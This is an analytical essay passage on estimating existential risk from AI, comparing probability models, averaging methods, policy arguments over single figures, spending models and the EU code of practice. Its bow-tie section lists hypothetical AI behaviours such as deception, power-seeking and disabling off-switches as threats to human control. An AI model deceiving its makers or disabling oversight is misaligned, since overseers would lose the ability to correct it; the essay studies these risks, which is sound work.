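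Despite the change of perspective, this model resembles Carlsmith's. A technical plateau roughly means that his first premise is false, and a ban makes his second one false. Both models multiply conditions for catastrophe, so middling estimates lead to a low risk. In a model that multiplied conditions for *survival*, middling estimates would lead to a high risk. For example, if four separate things each had a 50% chance of going right, the risk would be 6.25% if humanity needed only one of them to go right, and 93.75% if it needed all four. Before trusting either figure, a forecaster has to decide which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

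The safeguards may also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties they raise for alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in conflict with humanity are also harder to control. Their formula accounts for this only if the user lowers the estimated chance that oversight works when alignment has failed. If the moderate optimist lowered it from 50% to 20%, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

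Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions the model's structure in a published reply because she thinks it assumes a decisive catastrophe, in Kasirzadeh's sense, and leaves out the accumulative kind. If progress stops at a technical plateau, the model treats humanity as safe, although ordinary AI systems could still cause an accumulative collapse.

Vredenburgh compares this to banking, where decades of deregulation let banks hold smaller reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system was vulnerable. For the same reason, she doubts an accident would lead to a ban in time to stop an accumulative collapse. She also objects that the definition of destruction omits a future in which people survive and keep their autonomy but AI takes so many resources that their lives are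 miserable.

Her first objection affects optimists' estimates the most. Suppose a plateau still leaves a 3% chance of an accumulative catastrophe (an invented figure). The strong optimist gives the two plateaus a combined 99% chance, so the total risk rises about 300-fold, from 0.01% to about 3%. The pessimist gives them only 19%, so the total rises by 0.6 percentage points.

### Drawing survey answers at random

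The models described so far use one number for each step. An essay written for a 2022 contest on AI forecasts replaced each number with the whole range of answers from the survey of 42 people. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that estimated the probability that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, then multiplies them. The author repeated this 5,000 times for a version of Carlsmith's chain.

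About half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. According to the essay, one low answer pulls the product down, and no high answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. The essay's headline figure for the risk was 1.6%, far below what most respondents believed.

However, two choices in the calculation produced most of that reduction. One was to mix answers from different people. A commenter imagined one person who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%, because nearly every set of six answers includes at least one from the first person. Mixing makes sense if people's errors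 on different steps are unrelated, but not if one person is more optimistic than the other about AI in general.

The other choice was the kind of average. The essay used a geometric mean, which multiplies numbers and takes a root, where the ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds them and divides. The author later reported what happens without the mixing, so the two effects can be separated:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
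|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cut the arithmetic mean by almost half. Switching to the geometric mean cut it by a further factor of six.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be fairly easy to control, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 40% risk. Out of 1,000 such worlds, on average 5 of the 500 low-risk worlds and 200 of the 500 high-risk worlds end in catastrophe. The overall probability is therefore 205 in 1,000, or 20.5%, which is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 40%.

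The geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.40), or about 6.3%, but a forecaster with these beliefs should not give that as the probability. The two worlds are like two urns of 100 balls, one with 1 red ball and the other with 40, where a coin toss decides which urn to draw from. Someone who thought the chance of drawing a red ball was 6.3% would be willing to sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red. The chance is actually 20.5%, so that person would lose an average of $10.50 per ticket.

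The geometric mean of probabilities is also inconsistent. Applied to the chance of *no* catastrophe, it gives √(0.99 × 0.60), or 77.1%, which adds up with the 6.3% chance of catastrophe to only 83.4%. The contest essay avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds in the two worlds are 1 to 99 and 40 to 60, and their geometric mean corresponds to a 7.6% chance of catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is then 92.4%, so the two add up to 100%. But 7.6% is still much too low for someone who believes that either world could be the real one.

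The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine the forecasts of two experts who have both considered the whole question, such as one who estimates 1% and another who estimates 40%. It did better than the arithmetic mean in two large tests on past forecasts. However, one of its main defenders recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another.

The contest essay treated its 5,000 products as worlds that humanity might be living in, and concluded that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. On that interpretation, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 9.6%, or 17.3% without the mixing. The essay used the geometric mean by default but treated the distribution as more important than any average, because the best policy for a low-risk world may be wrong for a high-risk one.

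That is a fair point, but the distribution depends on what one treats as already settled. Another commenter gave the example of a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. That chance could come from two equally likely urns with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or from a 90% chance of an urn with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of one with a 99.1% risk. In the second case we "probably live in a low-risk world", though the overall danger is the same. The survey answers can't show which description fits AI, or whether people could still change which urn they draw from.

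### A tree of possible worlds

Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a model that averages over worlds explicitly. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built it in 2026 as a website where people enter their own probabilities. The tree first divides possible worlds into those where AI makes catastrophe more likely and those where it doesn't. If *A* stands for the first group and *E* for catastrophe, then:

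P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* given not *A*)

The tree then splits the worlds where AI adds to the danger. In some, most of the danger comes from a single AI system, and in others from several. For the single system, the user estimates whether it can represent the danger it causes and, if so, whether it expects the catastrophe. Here is the whole tree with invented figures:

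| Kind of world | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't add to the danger | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Danger from several AI systems | 42% | 15% | 6.3% |
| Single AI that can't represent the danger | 7% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Single AI that expects the catastrophe | 7% | 60% | 4.2% |
| Single AI that doesn't expect it | 14% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.2% |

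The tree's contributions can be added without the double counting that occurs when people add overlapping pathways, because the world can be of only one kind. Adding the five risks in the third column would give a meaningless 97%, because each risk applies only in its own kind of world.

A later post from the project calls the branches both "independent" and "mutually exclusive". Events with nonzero probability can't be both, because if one of two mutually exclusive events happens, the probability of the other falls to zero. In the table, learning that the danger comes from a single AI lowers the probability of "several AI systems" from 42% to 0%. The post also notes that raising the probability of one branch must lower the others. The wording mistake doesn't affect the formula, which only requires that the branches exclude one another and cover every possibility.

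When people enter ranges, the range for the total depends on whether the inputs are treated as independent. The website offers a "worst case" setting, which takes every input at its lowest or highest value, and an "independent" one, which draws each input separately. Suppose each risk in the table could be anywhere from half to one and a half times its listed value. The worst-case range for the total is 6.6% to 19.8%. With independent draws it shrinks to roughly 9% to 17%, because high draws in some branches offset low ones in others. Herrington generally recommends the independent setting. But someone who is too optimistic about one kind of AI system is probably too optimistic about the rest, in which case the worst-case range may be closer to the truth.

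The tree is most useful for finding out why two people disagree. In one of Herrington's examples, two users put the risk in worlds with several AI systems at 10% and 15%. Adopting the second user's figure would raise the first user's total by 2.2 percentage points. If that is most of the difference between their totals, they can focus their discussion on that estimate. While building the tree, the team also noticed a possibility they had mostly overlooked, that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI might destroy humanity by mistake.

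Readers complained that the tree leaves out the questions that matter most to them, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will agree on a ban. One reader thought the last two splits were irrelevant to the risk. Users can account for these influences only in the numbers they enter, where nobody else can see them.

### A bow-tie simulation with a narrow interval

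Engineers often use bow-tie diagrams to analyse industrial accidents. The accident is the knot in the middle. The left side shows the threats that could cause it and the barriers meant to stop them, and the right side shows the possible consequences and the barriers meant to limit them. A preprint from June 2026 applied this method to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070.

It has six threats: rapid self-improvement, the pursuit of power, deception, values that people can no longer correct, disabled off-switches, and deliberate misuse. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. For deception, the central estimates are:

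0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The first number is the probability of the threat. The other three are the probabilities that training the AI to accept correction fails, that monitoring it fails, and that other alignment techniques fail. The model adds the results for the six threats. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing every number at random from a range rather than using only the central estimates. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results were between 11.3% and 14.4%.

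This interval is very narrow for a question on which experts differ by factors of a hundred or more. Each of the 23 numbers behind the estimate has a fairly wide range. The starting probability for deception, for example, runs from 15% to 30%. But the simulation draws each number separately, so a high draw for one is usually offset by a low draw for another. This offsetting may explain the narrow interval, which the preprint takes as a sign that the results are robust.

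A rough calculation from the published ranges confirms this. If the inputs vary independently, about 90% of the results should be between 11% and 15%, slightly wider than the reported interval. If they all rise and fall together, the 90% interval is 6% to 23%:

| How the inputs vary | 90% interval for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Reported by the preprint | 11.3–14.4% |
| Independently (recalculated) | About 11–15% |
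| All together (recalculated) | About 6–23% |

The truth is presumably somewhere between the last two rows. The barrier "scalable alignment techniques" appears under three threats, and the model draws a separate value for each. If those techniques are weak against deception, they will probably be weak against the other two threats as well. The interval also means little, because in the preprint's own sensitivity test, setting only the six starting probabilities to their lowest or highest values gives 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside it.

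The central estimate also depends on the assumption that the barriers against each threat fail independently, which makes three weak barriers quite a strong defence when combined. If all the barriers against a threat failed whenever the strongest one did, the total would be about 39% instead of 13%. The model may also overestimate the risk, because it treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, although a single AI system could deceive its makers, gather resources and disable its off-switch. If the threats overlapped completely, the total would be about 3%.

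Losing control wouldn't necessarily lead to an existential catastrophe either, because people might limit the damage. The preprint estimates how often they could do so on the right-hand side of its diagram. With its central figures for these barriers, the chance that humanity is marginalised, disempowered or killed is about 2.9%, and the chance that non-human values take permanent hold is about 5%. Both outcomes could easily happen together, so adding the percentages could count some cases twice.

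The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and interprets it as a sign that mitigation would work in most cases after control is lost. This misreads the formula, which multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mainly because control usually isn't lost in the simulation. Without that factor, the inputs give a severity of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can happen together.

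The 12.8% is close to other published estimates, but this adds little support because many of the inputs come from those same estimates, including Carlsmith's, Ord's and the AI Impacts survey. According to the preprint's notes, many of the numbers are inferred because the source gives no direct figure. The simulation applies a formula to these judgments but adds no new evidence about how often the barriers fail.

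A 2025 framework for probabilistic risk assessment of AI also adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors use it to examine a particular AI system rather than all AI up to 2070. They trace how the system's features could lead to harm in society, assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A tool then combines the risks into a report card with overall estimates. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 12.8%, but if one failure appears under several risks, the overall estimate can still count it more than once.

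### Pathways the models include and leave out

None of these models gives separate figures for accident, misuse and structural risk that a reader could add up.

| Model | Accident | Misuse | Structural | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Takeover by misaligned AI | Left out | Only as a reason to build or deploy risky AI | To 2070 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Included | Included, but with little separate analysis | Slow collapse left out | A few thousand years |
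| Contest essay | Takeover by misaligned AI | Deliberately excluded | Left out | No deadline |
| AI Safety Camp tree | Included, across several branches | Included, across several branches | Included, across several branches | Chosen by the user |
| Bow-tie simulation | Five of the six threats | One threat | Left out as a threat | To 2070 |

The contest essay's model gives a lower risk estimate when deliberate misuse becomes more likely. The essay is only about AI that is out of control, so one of the model's steps is the probability that nobody deliberately orders the AI to wipe out humanity. If the chance of such an order rose from 10% to 40%, this step would fall from 90% to 60%, and the model's estimate would drop by a third even though the world would be more dangerous.

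Participants in the workshop on Carlsmith's model worried that focusing on takeover overlooks structural risk and suggests that survival depends only on avoiding power-seeking AI. A forecaster could add a separate estimate of structural risk to Carlsmith's 5%, but that estimate should leave out the effect of competition on takeover risk, because his second premise already accounts for incentives to build dangerous systems.

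## The case for and against stating a single figure

Carlsmith's model gave 5%, the bow-tie simulation gave 12.8%, and Christiano gave 46% while warning that even the first digit was unreliable. Governments and funders can use published figures like these to decide what to restrict or pay for, but people have long disputed whether they should.

### The objection from policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the fullest case against a single figure. They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of existential risk, because governments that limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owe them an explanation. They don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them. They consider three ways to justify a probability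 to a sceptic and argue that each fails for existential risk from AI.

One way to arrive at a figure is to count similar events. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it looks at, which is good enough for setting prices. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

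Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to a loss of control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which people might trust because of a good track record. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With the usual logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million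 forecasts to be confident that the other is better.

That number matters less than it seems to, because it assumes that the two forecast different events, most of which aren't rare, so noise hides the small difference between them. To test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks, someone could look only at the forecasts of 1%. If those forecasts were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 unrelated events happened (0.99³⁰⁰), so a few hundred questions could expose the habit. But it's hard to find 300 questions that resemble human extinction, so the argument about track records again runs into the lack of a reference class.

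### The replies and their targets

Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for one-off events several times, most fully in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues mainly against people who think such probabilities make no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on the principle and call their own objection empirical, but two of his arguments are still relevant to it.

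Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that policymakers would lose little by giving up numerical estimates. One of Alexander's objections is that "unlikely" can mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency planning a trip to Mars would act differently in the two cases. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. But this example also supports Alexander's point, because if Khan had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how differently she used the word.

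Alexander also argues that a probability can be more than a guess even without a model or a reference class. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, so an oil trader would do better with the team's figure than with a random one. He accepts that people should put less confidence in probabilities about AI. One objection is that forecasters who are well calibrated on impeachments may not be on extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

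In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied to the essay, arguing that probabilities let us track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones. The two sides disagree about how much we can learn about existential risk from a good record of forecasting milestones.

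Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They say they hold the two sides to different standards because high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom, so the people who want those limits have to defend the estimates. This premise is political, and one can reject it without trusting the forecasts any more. Someone who believes that developers need the public's consent before exposing it to an unknown danger would ask the developers for proof of safety, and the same lack of evidence would then count against building the AI.

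Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both concerns are fair, but their third reason is weaker. They say that scoring rules lead an uncertain forecaster to report a figure towards the upper end of a range, because there is a severe penalty for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. But as they explain in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If a forecaster's uncertainty runs from 0.01% to 10%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.4%. The mean is the right probability to give, for the same reason as in the example of the two urns.

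### A range with no preferred point

Researchers call uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, which model applies, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. Someone facing deep uncertainty might say that the risk is between 1% and 30% but have no reason to prefer any point in between. Theories of imprecise probability represent such a belief as the set of all probabilities the person hasn't ruled out. Unlike a bell curve over the same range, this set has no mean that could serve as a single estimate.

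Alexander thinks probabilities don't need this extra layer. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. On his view, 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. But new evidence should affect the two estimates differently. Ten heads in a row shouldn't change the estimate for a coin that is known to be fair. They should raise the estimate for the other coin to 11/12, or 92%, if every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start. A funder deciding whether to pay for an experiment would want to know how far the results could move a 50% estimate.

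Alexander also writes that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That rule gives inconsistent answers when the risk is divided into parts. A person who knew nothing about accidents, misuse or structural risk would give 50% to each, and if the three were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% rather than 50%. A range of 0–100% avoids the contradiction but gives no information. Alexander's larger point still holds, because nobody is that ignorant. We know, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

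Ranges have problems too. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI treaty at 10–80% and accepts a bet only if it looks good at every point in that range. One bet wins $30 if countries sign the treaty and loses $20 if they don't. Another wins $30 if they don't sign and loses $20 if they do. The first looks bad at 10% and the second at 80%, so the person refuses both, although together they guarantee a profit of $10. Judging the two bets together solves this case, but in practice the second offer may come years after the first. It is also hard to explain why the range should stop at exactly 80% and not at 81%.

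Combining ranges makes them wider. Suppose a forecaster gives 1–30% for accidents, 0.5–5% for misuse and 0–20% for structural risk (all invented).

| What the forecaster assumes about the pathways | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how they overlap | 1–55% |
| Independent | 1.5–47% |
| Mutually exclusive | 1.5–55% |
| Mutually exclusive, with misuse high when accidents are low | 6–50.5% |

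The last row covers the case where better alignment makes misuse easier. If alignment goes badly, the risk is 30% from accidents and 0.5% from misuse. If it goes well, the risk is 1% from accidents and 5% from misuse. The two risks can't both be at their lowest, so the lower end of the total rises from 1.5% to 6%. A forecaster who publishes a separate range for each of the three pathways hides this connection, and would do better to publish a few scenarios, each with its own figure for every pathway.

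Replacing the range 1–55% with its midpoint, 28%, hides how uncertain the estimate is. A range of 27–29% has the same midpoint, but a person who holds that range knows far more. The midpoint also depends on the scale. In ratio terms, it is √(1 × 55), or about 7.4%, because 55 is about as many times larger than 7.4 as 7.4 is than 1. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10% would act on a figure of 28% but not on 7.4%.

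Even people who object to stating a single figure face strong pressure to give one. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's contest essay that drew survey answers at random, warns against relying on averages, yet its summary begins with a single headline figure.

### What could narrow the range for each pathway

The range for misuse is the easiest to narrow because there are records of past attacks. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that terrorism, unlike AI, has caused enough deaths to establish a trend, but still considers such data mostly unreliable for estimating extinction risk. New evidence can at least shift parts of the estimate. For example, tests of how much an AI model helps a novice can change the estimate of how many people are able to make a pathogen.

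Counting helps less with accidents. A trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, as titotal says, but it would describe today's systems and not the ones people are worried about. The range of 1–30% depends largely on the technical question of whether current methods for training and monitoring AI will still work on systems much more capable than their overseers. The risk may be close to 1% if they will and may be close to 30% if they won't, so almost anyone with an estimate of 15% would move toward one end of the range on learning the answer.

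Structural risk may remain uncertain even in hindsight. A gradual loss of human influence has no obvious date, and two historians who lived through the same decades could disagree about whether it had happened. They would also have to compare the result with a world without AI, where great powers would still have competed and wealth might still have become more concentrated, and nobody agrees on what that world would look like. Counting democracies instead would give a clear answer, but a large fall in their number could be very bad without being an existential catastrophe.

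### Estimates that change the risk

A published estimate may also change what people do. Suppose governments respond strongly if the published figure is above 10% and do little otherwise, and that the risk is 5% if they respond strongly and 20% if they do little. Publishing any figure above 10% would then bring the risk down to 5%, and publishing 10% or less would leave it at 20%, so no single figure would be accurate once published.

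If governments react more gradually, a consistent figure may exist. For example, if the probability of a strong response is five times the published estimate, publishing 11.4% produces a 57% chance of a strong response, and the risk is 20% − 0.57 × 15% = 11.4%. But a minister who saw only the 11.4% could not tell that a strong response would cut the risk by 15 percentage points. The two conditional figures, 20% without a strong response and 5% with one, show this reduction and stay correct whatever the government decides. Publishing a high estimate could also increase the risk, if it convinced rival governments that AI was powerful enough to be worth racing for.

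Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why a risk figure that assumes no response is hard to define for AI. For asteroids, one can leave out human activity. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid, the overall risk would be about zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. For climate change, a company with no incentive to cut emissions will ignore them, which gives a reasonably clear baseline. AI has no such baseline because, as Christiano also noted, safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But forecasters must define "nobody does anything" before they can estimate the risk in that case.

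Published estimates also influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this in tournaments that score people on how well they predict one another. The medians from 2022 are now public, so the easy strategy in a repeat tournament is to adjust them slightly. Suppose three forecasters would say 1%, 10% and 30% on their own, but each gives 70% weight to a published figure of 10%. Their answers become 7.3%, 10% and 16%. The forecasters now seem to agree much more, though none of them has learned anything about AI.

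The same few figures also recur across different kinds of work. The AI Impacts survey is a source for the bow-tie simulation, is probably in the training data of the language models that Kauk questioned, and appears in economic work on how much to spend. A reader who sees "5–10%" in all three may mistake it for several independent findings. Forecasters can limit this problem by writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's and naming the sources that influenced it.

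### Whether to act at all

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

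In his model, people decide what share of GDP, *x*, to spend each year before a single moment of danger. With a wait of ten years, the remaining risk of extinction is:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)¹⁰ˣ]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything and φ is the part of it that money could ever remove. The last parameter, ξ, is the fraction of that removable part that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and the other two at one half. He counts only people who are alive now and gives future generations no weight. The best spending for different levels of risk is then as follows, with the last two rows recalculated from his formulas:

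| Risk with no spending | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | About 40% |
| 30% | About 50% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%, and where someone's range lies relative to that threshold matters more than how wide it is. Someone with a range of 1–30% doesn't need a single figure to decide whether to act, because every point in the range supports spending at least 15.8% of GDP. Someone with a range of 0.1–1% has a problem, because the low end supports spending nothing and the high end supports spending 15.8%.

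Narayanan and Kapoor would see this table as a warning because it shows the step they fear, from a number that nobody can justify to a drastic policy. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply average researchers' opinions. Jones cites such a survey to show that the risk deserves attention, though his 1% figure is well below the survey's medians.

The effectiveness of spending is also a weak input, because there is no historical record from which to estimate it. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best spending at a risk of 1% would fall to zero, so no level of risk is enough by itself to show that spending is worthwhile. To account for the uncertainty, Jones draws the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of the simulations, and the average of the best amounts was 8.1% of GDP.

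But a government doesn't know which simulation it is living in, so it has to choose one amount for all of them. A rough calculation with Jones's ranges, and the wait fixed at ten years, puts that amount at about 12%. This is higher than the average because overspending in a safe world does less harm than underspending in a dangerous one. If the risk is unrelated to how well spending works, only the mean risk affects the answer, so a range of 0–2% leads to the same decision as a flat 1%. A point estimate is then enough for someone prepared to average over the possibilities, but not for someone who thinks there is no basis for any particular average.

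Jones acknowledges in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that he can't say what the right amount is. Gilson describes the two scenarios Jones has in mind, a weapon such as an engineered virus in the wrong hands (misuse risk) and a superintelligent AI that wipes people out, perhaps without malice (accident risk). The model doesn't represent structural risk separately, and it uses a single set of inputs for misuse and accident, even though money might work much better against one than the other.

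### Choosing between interventions

The level of risk matters less for the many decisions about where to spend the next dollar. A commenter on the forum post *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* imagines an adviser telling a decision-maker that the risk is 27.45% and that 13.725% is still too high. The decision-maker replies that the number is no use and asks what else would halve the risk.

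The commenter is right about choices within one pathway. If one programme would halve misuse risk and another at the same price would cut it by a third, the first is better whether misuse risk is 0.5% or 5%. To choose between pathways, a funder also needs the ratio of the risks. Halving misuse risk beats cutting accident risk by a tenth only if accidents are less than five times as likely as misuse. With the ranges above, accidents could be anywhere from 0.2 to 60 times as likely, so a funder can't choose from the ranges alone. A funder who is confident that the ratio is between two and four can choose the misuse programme without a view on the total risk.

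Conditional forecasts provide this kind of information more directly. The biosecurity experts expected better models to raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic to 1.5%, and safeguards to bring it back to 0.4%. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is an estimate of the safeguards' value, which a funder could compare with their cost. The comparison would still be useful if both risk estimates were somewhat wrong.

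### Acting on a range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their conclusion wanted such policies to also help if the risk is high. Methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty formalise this idea. Some calculate each option's regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have.

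In this invented example, a catastrophe costs 100 units. Safeguards cost 0.5 units and remove 30% of the risk, while a long pause in AI development costs 5 units and removes 80% of it. Each entry is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

| Risk with no new policy | Do nothing | Safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
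| 30% | 30.0 | 21.5 | 11.0 |

If the risk could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, safeguards are the cautious choice. They are never more than about 0.5 units worse than the best option, whereas doing nothing could be 3 units worse and a pause almost 5. If the range extends to 30%, safeguards could be 10.5 units worse, and a pause has the smallest worst-case regret. The method therefore doesn't require a single probability, but the decision now depends on the top of the range, which is at least as hard to justify. At 0.1%, safeguards also fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test unless the safeguards have other benefits worth half a unit, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks.

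Governments can also agree in advance to act on particular warning signs. Each sign has to be both measurable and important, and these requirements conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought performance on such exams was little indication of AI's effects on the world.

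The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines several of these approaches. The code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify, but not as a single percentage. It also lets them use a score such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. This makes it easier to comply honestly, but companies become harder to compare, since "unlikely" could mean 5% at one and 25% at another.

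What a developer may do with a model depends mainly on tiers of capability. The European Commission's text requires these tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers also forecast when their models will pass the next tier and explain their assumptions. They can give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must leave a safety margin for errors, including those found in similar past assessments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how risk modelling, tests of the model and monitoring after release all contribute to the estimate. In July 2026, officials and signatories discussed using data on how people use the models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

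The code names four risks every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is accident risk, and the others are mostly misuse. None is mainly structural, although the European Commission's text lists concentration of power among the further examples developers should draw on. The four are roughly the risks a company can test for in its own model. Developers also have to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the acceptance criteria include no formula for combining the separate estimates.
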